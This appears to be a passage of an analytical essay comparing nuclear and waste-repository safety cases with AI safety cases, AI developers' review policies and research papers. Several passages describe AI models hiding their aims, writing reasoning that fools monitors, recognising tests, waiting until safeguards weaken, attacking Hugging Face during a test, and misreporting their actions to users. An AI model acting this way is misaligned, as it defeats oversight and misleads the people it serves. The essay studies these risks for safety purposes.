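If cracked graphite jams the control rods at a station like Hunterston, operators can use nitrogen to keep the reactor shut down. Nitrogen absorbs neutrons and, unlike the rods, does not need a straight channel, so a bent core is much less likely to disable both systems. OpenAI also describes several layers of protection, intended to limit the harm if one fails.

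If three layers each fail once in 100 attempts and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. Reliability engineers often allow for shared causes by assuming that a fixed fraction of failures, called the beta factor, disables every layer at once. With a beta factor of 5 per cent, all three layers fail together about once in 2,000 attempts, or 500 times as often.

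The fraction could be much higher for AI. A model that hides its aims may pass the developer's behaviour tests and also write reasoning that looks harmless to a monitor. If the monitor is a copy of the same model, it may miss the same things. A model with hidden aims could also wait to act until several layers were weak, which a corroding container cannot do.

The most useful extra layer is therefore one that works regardless of how the model behaves, such as isolation. OpenAI relies heavily on isolation during training. As people gain access to a model, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system, so the argument from independent barriers is weaker after release than in the laboratory.

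### Several lines of evidence

Waste agencies can point to uranium deposits that have stayed in place for very long periods. No AI system has a comparable record, so developers look to earlier models. But an earlier model is usually less capable than its successor, so it cannot show the effects of greater capability. By contrast, ONR let Hunterston's Reactor 4 restart partly because the slightly older Reactor 3 had already shown the effects of more cracking.

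A developer can partly reverse the order by using a model internally before releasing it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and later restored limited access. Real use therefore provided evidence separate from the existing tests, and OpenAI used it to correct their gaps.

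Clymer and colleagues list sixteen arguments that an AI system is safe in *Safety Cases* (2024). They rate each on how soon a developer could use it, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would work for very powerful systems. None gets the top rating on all three. Monitoring, reasoning that the model writes out, and testbeds score highest overall.

Combining these arguments might make up for their individual weaknesses, but the first two both depend partly on models writing out any intention to cheat. Monitoring reveals much more when they do. If models stopped writing out such intentions, both arguments would weaken, so a developer that used both should not count them as fully independent.

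### Staged and reversible decisions

SKB needs approval before each stage at Forsmark, and no waste can leak from the repository until SKB buries the first canister. OpenAI has a similar sequence of research, internal use and external release, with a safety review before each move. But in AI, even the first stage can be dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face came from a test, before any decision to release the models in the form being tested. A review only before release would come too late to prevent this kind of harm.

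Reversing a decision is easier with AI in one respect, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers far faster than a waste agency could dig up a canister. But the company cannot recall a model once outsiders have a copy of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), or undo an attack that the model has already carried out.

Staging also requires someone willing to refuse the next step. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is an encouraging example. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and was not always honest with users about what it had done. OpenAI gave something up by cancelling, because Anthropic had the stronger models at the time, in thezvi's view. However, refusing was easier because OpenAI had released the predecessor less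 than a month earlier and hoped to use the same base model for later versions.

In August, OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it studied smaller ones. This helps if problems appear at a small scale first, but small runs may not reveal an ability that emerges suddenly, as one did on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network.

### Scheduled review

The five-year reviews in New Mexico are reasonable because salt and drilling practices change slowly. If the time horizon of a developer's best model doubles every 122 days, it grows about 2.8-fold in six months and more than 30,000-fold in five years. The second figure is not a forecast, but AI changes too quickly for developers to adopt the nuclear timetable. Even a six-monthly review can only be a backstop, and developers will have to make most revisions in response to new evidence or a new model.

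### Should AI borrow more from safety engineering?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that AI researchers have adopted the safety case without much of the practice behind it. Buhl et al. and Clymer et al. support safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in other dangerous industries. Feakins et al. reply that this record no longer supports the proposal if AI developers drop the methods those industries use.

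Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and bird-strike tests are only one step. They want AI developers to document such choices. A developer might record how it limited a model's knowledge of weapons, or why it chose a design that could make the model's reasoning harder to read. It would also name the person who accepted the remaining risk.

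Such records would be useful partly because a model cannot distort them by recognising that it is being tested. But good records of an AI model's development are weaker evidence than good records of an engine's design. Engineers can calculate how a fan blade's shape affects its strength, while developers have no comparable theory of how training choices affect a model's behaviour. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI.

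Feakins and colleagues also recommend the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. They suggest it for catastrophic AI risks because even a tiny probability of unlimited harm seems to imply an unlimited risk. However, the principle does not solve that problem, because if the harm really is unlimited, no reduction in risk can cost grossly more than it is worth. Someone still has to put a finite value on the catastrophe or set a maximum probability for it.

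Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, offer a wider structure that they call balanced, integrated and grounded. It has four linked arguments:

- an ethical argument that weighs safety against aims such as fairness and privacy
- an argument about the whole system in which the model works
- an argument about models trained for one purpose
- an argument about general-purpose models and their dangerous abilities

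One of their examples is a system that advises doctors on treating sepsis. It should not needlessly recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Developers can build this clinical requirement into training by penalising the model for such advice. If one argument covers both the requirement and the training, a change to either prompts a check of the other.

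This approach suits a hospital, where staff know the patients, the users and the likely hazards. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the developer cannot list everything people will do with it. Habli and colleagues are right that a model needs some context to cause harm. A malicious user, for example, needs materials as well as instructions to make a weapon. But an agent with internet access can move into a context that its developer never considered.

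Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics find little robust evidence that safety cases work, and that industries adopt them mainly because they seem sensible. Ibrahim Habli of the University of York co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent endorsements of the approach.

Some AI safety researchers think safety engineering is the wrong model altogether. An aircraft has many parts that engineers understand, and the difficulty is keeping track of them all. An AI system may consist of a few parts that nobody understands. It may also face an opponent, which could be a user seeking help with a crime or the model itself.

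A safeguard's failure rate means something different when someone is trying to defeat it. If a safeguard stops 99.9 per cent of harmful requests, a single attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, but someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. That person can then reuse the successful wording or share it. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields with significant differences, which unintentionally supports the sceptics.

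The objection applies more to probabilities than to the structure of a safety case. A developer facing an opponent still has to state its claims, give its evidence and look for reasons why it might be wrong. Some AI hazards, such as a mistaken drug dose, involve no opponent. Researchers can investigate whether a particular model works against its developer, though possible deception by the model makes this harder. Developers could therefore use ordinary failure rates for accidental harm and security methods for deliberate attacks.

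Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, objects that writing safety cases harms researchers' thinking, and argues that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. This is close to Leveson's concern about confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development, and that Greenblatt is criticising "paper safety", meaning documents that merely confirm what the company already wanted to do. Their description of a proper safety case is fair as an ideal, but the Nimrod safety case was also paper safety, and it came from an industry with long experience of the method.

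A comparison can still be useful when the method doesn't transfer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and finds that researchers often learn from nuclear policies that would fail for AI. One such lesson is that AI capability has no conservation law. Most of the reviewed works concern weapons, strategy and treaties, while the research on domestic safety regulation is fairly new.

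### Keeping the argument current

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a safety case for AI goes out of date so easily. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Assessors often have no correct answers to score it against, so they compare it with an existing process. The model's supplier may also change it without the knowledge of the organisation that wrote the safety case.

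Comparing a model with an existing process gives limited assurance. Lee and colleagues illustrate their method with a government system that evaluates bids. If officials and the system each wrongly reject 5 per cent of sound bids, the system is no worse on average. But 5 per cent may be too many, and the system's errors may mainly affect one type of company.

Unannounced changes are easier to deal with. A hospital that tests a model in January has little evidence about a version the supplier substitutes in March. The hospital could require the supplier to keep the tested version available or to give enough notice for the new version to be tested.

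In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed a dynamic safety case management system for frontier AI. It would link claims to measurements and prompt developers to revise a claim when a measurement it depends on changes. Lee and colleagues build on this idea with separate tools for writing, checking and storing safety cases. Government bodies or accredited outsiders would do the checking. If the store kept every version, an auditor could see whether a developer had weakened a claim after a bad result.

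Lee and colleagues describe their categories of claims and evidence as overlapping, so two developers could classify the same argument differently. The tender system is also a much easier test than a frontier model that might help someone attack a power grid. Linking a claim to live test results adds little if the model recognises the tests.

Keeping a safety case current does not establish how much confidence it deserves. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate this for part of an argument that a model could not give attackers dangerous help with cyber attacks. That part had seven components, and to be 95 per cent confident in all seven together, they needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in each. With 90 per cent confidence in each, confidence in all seven would be only 48 per cent. An argument with 100 such components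 would need about 99.95 per cent confidence in each to reach 95 per cent overall.

These figures assume that every component has to be true and that the components are independent. Barrett and colleagues noted that several different arguments for the same claim might improve the result, and they used two methods that Bloomfield and Rushby have withdrawn from general use. The calculation is therefore a reason to be wary of long chains of claims, but it doesn't show that every AI safety case will fail.

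Barrett and colleagues also point out that a more modest claim may deserve more confidence. Suppose a developer is 90 per cent sure that a model poses no risk. On the most pessimistic reading, which Bishop and colleagues used for reactor software, the chance of harm could still be 10 per cent. If the developer is instead 98 per cent sure that the chance of harm is no more than 1 per cent, the worst case is about 3 per cent, so the weaker claim gives better assurance.

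Barrett and colleagues estimated probabilities for individual claims by adapting the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and revise them after seeing the group's views. They used language models in place of the experts, which lets outsiders repeat the exercise. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that an estimate is right. Barrett and colleagues also recommend appointing outside challengers explicitly to find flaws. Such challengers seem more useful than the probabilities, which Barrett and colleagues found hard to produce credibly.

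### Who has to revise an AI safety case, and when?

The EU's code of practice gives developers of general-purpose AI a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models write a model report on the risks and safeguards. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it intends to meet this duty. OpenAI said that its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks.

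OpenAI has since added other rules. In August 2026 it set a time limit for responding to serious security alerts. On 29 September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). The safety reviews between stages followed in its November account. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a further OpenAI proposal for capability limits that all developers would share.

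| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Deadline | Reviewer | If safety is in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU model report, as OpenAI applies it | Reason to think the grounds for accepting a model's risk have materially weakened | None stated; separate check every six months | OpenAI, with oversight by its Irish company's board; outside experts optional | New risk assessment and updated report |
| OpenAI's alert rule | Likely breach of a critical security boundary | 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm | OpenAI's safety, security and research staff | Staff pause the activity |
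| OpenAI's training guidelines | Misaligned actions, or too much recognition of tests | Immediate for priority alerts | On-call staff | Run pauses, or a set threshold blocks progress |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | Proposed move to the next stage | Before the move | OpenAI; its advisory group and a board committee may take part | Model stays at its current stage |
| Shared capability limits, proposed | Model about to pass a set limit | Before it passes | Not settled | Not settled |

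The alert rule is the closest parallel to Hunterston's restart threshold. Staff must stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so delay does not favour continuing. However, the rule covers only that activity, not the claim that the model is safe.

The duty to update the model report is broader but less definite. OpenAI gives further training, riskier uses and serious incidents as examples of possible triggers. It also documents foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risk would no longer hold. This resembles writing down in advance what would make it withdraw the claim. But OpenAI does not promise to publish those conditions, so outsiders may be unable to tell when one has occurred.

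Every six months, OpenAI decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It makes an exception if a model's abilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model at least as safe as a comparable one under the code. A company that releases models frequently could often use the second exception, even though customers may keep using the old model. The first exception makes sense only because new evidence of danger triggers an update separately. A safety case may need revision even when the thing it covers has not changed, for example when researchers learn something new about how copper corrodes.

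OpenAI promises that if it finds before release that a model's remaining risk is too high, it will not release the model without more safeguards. It makes no equally clear promise to withdraw a model already in use. At Drigg, by contrast, the operator knew that disposal would end when Vault 8 was full unless the Environment Agency accepted a better safety case.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for models with "High" capability. Models with "Critical" capability, the most dangerous level, also need them during development. Requiring safeguards during development is more useful for a model that could cause harm in a test.

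OpenAI describes full safety cases for training as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, but it did not say what confidence they must reach.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other tests, for the shared limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between 10 equally likely next pieces of text. One advantage of perplexity is that it usually improves gradually during training, while success rates on tests of dangerous tasks can stay at zero and then jump.

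Yet perplexity is several steps removed from the harm, like rainfall in a dose calculation. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Comparison is hard partly because models divide text into pieces of different lengths. If two models assign the same probability to a passage, but one divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 50, a perplexity of 10 for the first is equivalent to 100 for the second. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

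In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its own policy with one built around published risk reports and plans for improving safety, and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. A pause may do little good if a less careful company takes the lead. But a competitor's progress does not make Anthropic's own models safer, and a nuclear operator could not justify running a cracked reactor by saying that a rival was about to open one.

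Anthropic has sometimes done more than that condition requires. It delayed initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it says was unrelated to any security incidents. It also invited METR to examine its claim about AI-driven research, but a review by invitation is weaker than one a company cannot refuse.

Developers have long recognised the need for outside checks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, their policies typically require tests during training and before and after release, and include an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards. Thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. It could give reviewers common safety standards, which Barrett and colleagues and Feakins and colleagues both find lacking in frontier AI. But the companies would be founding the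 body that sets their own standards, and nobody yet knows whether it could stop one of them from training or releasing a model.
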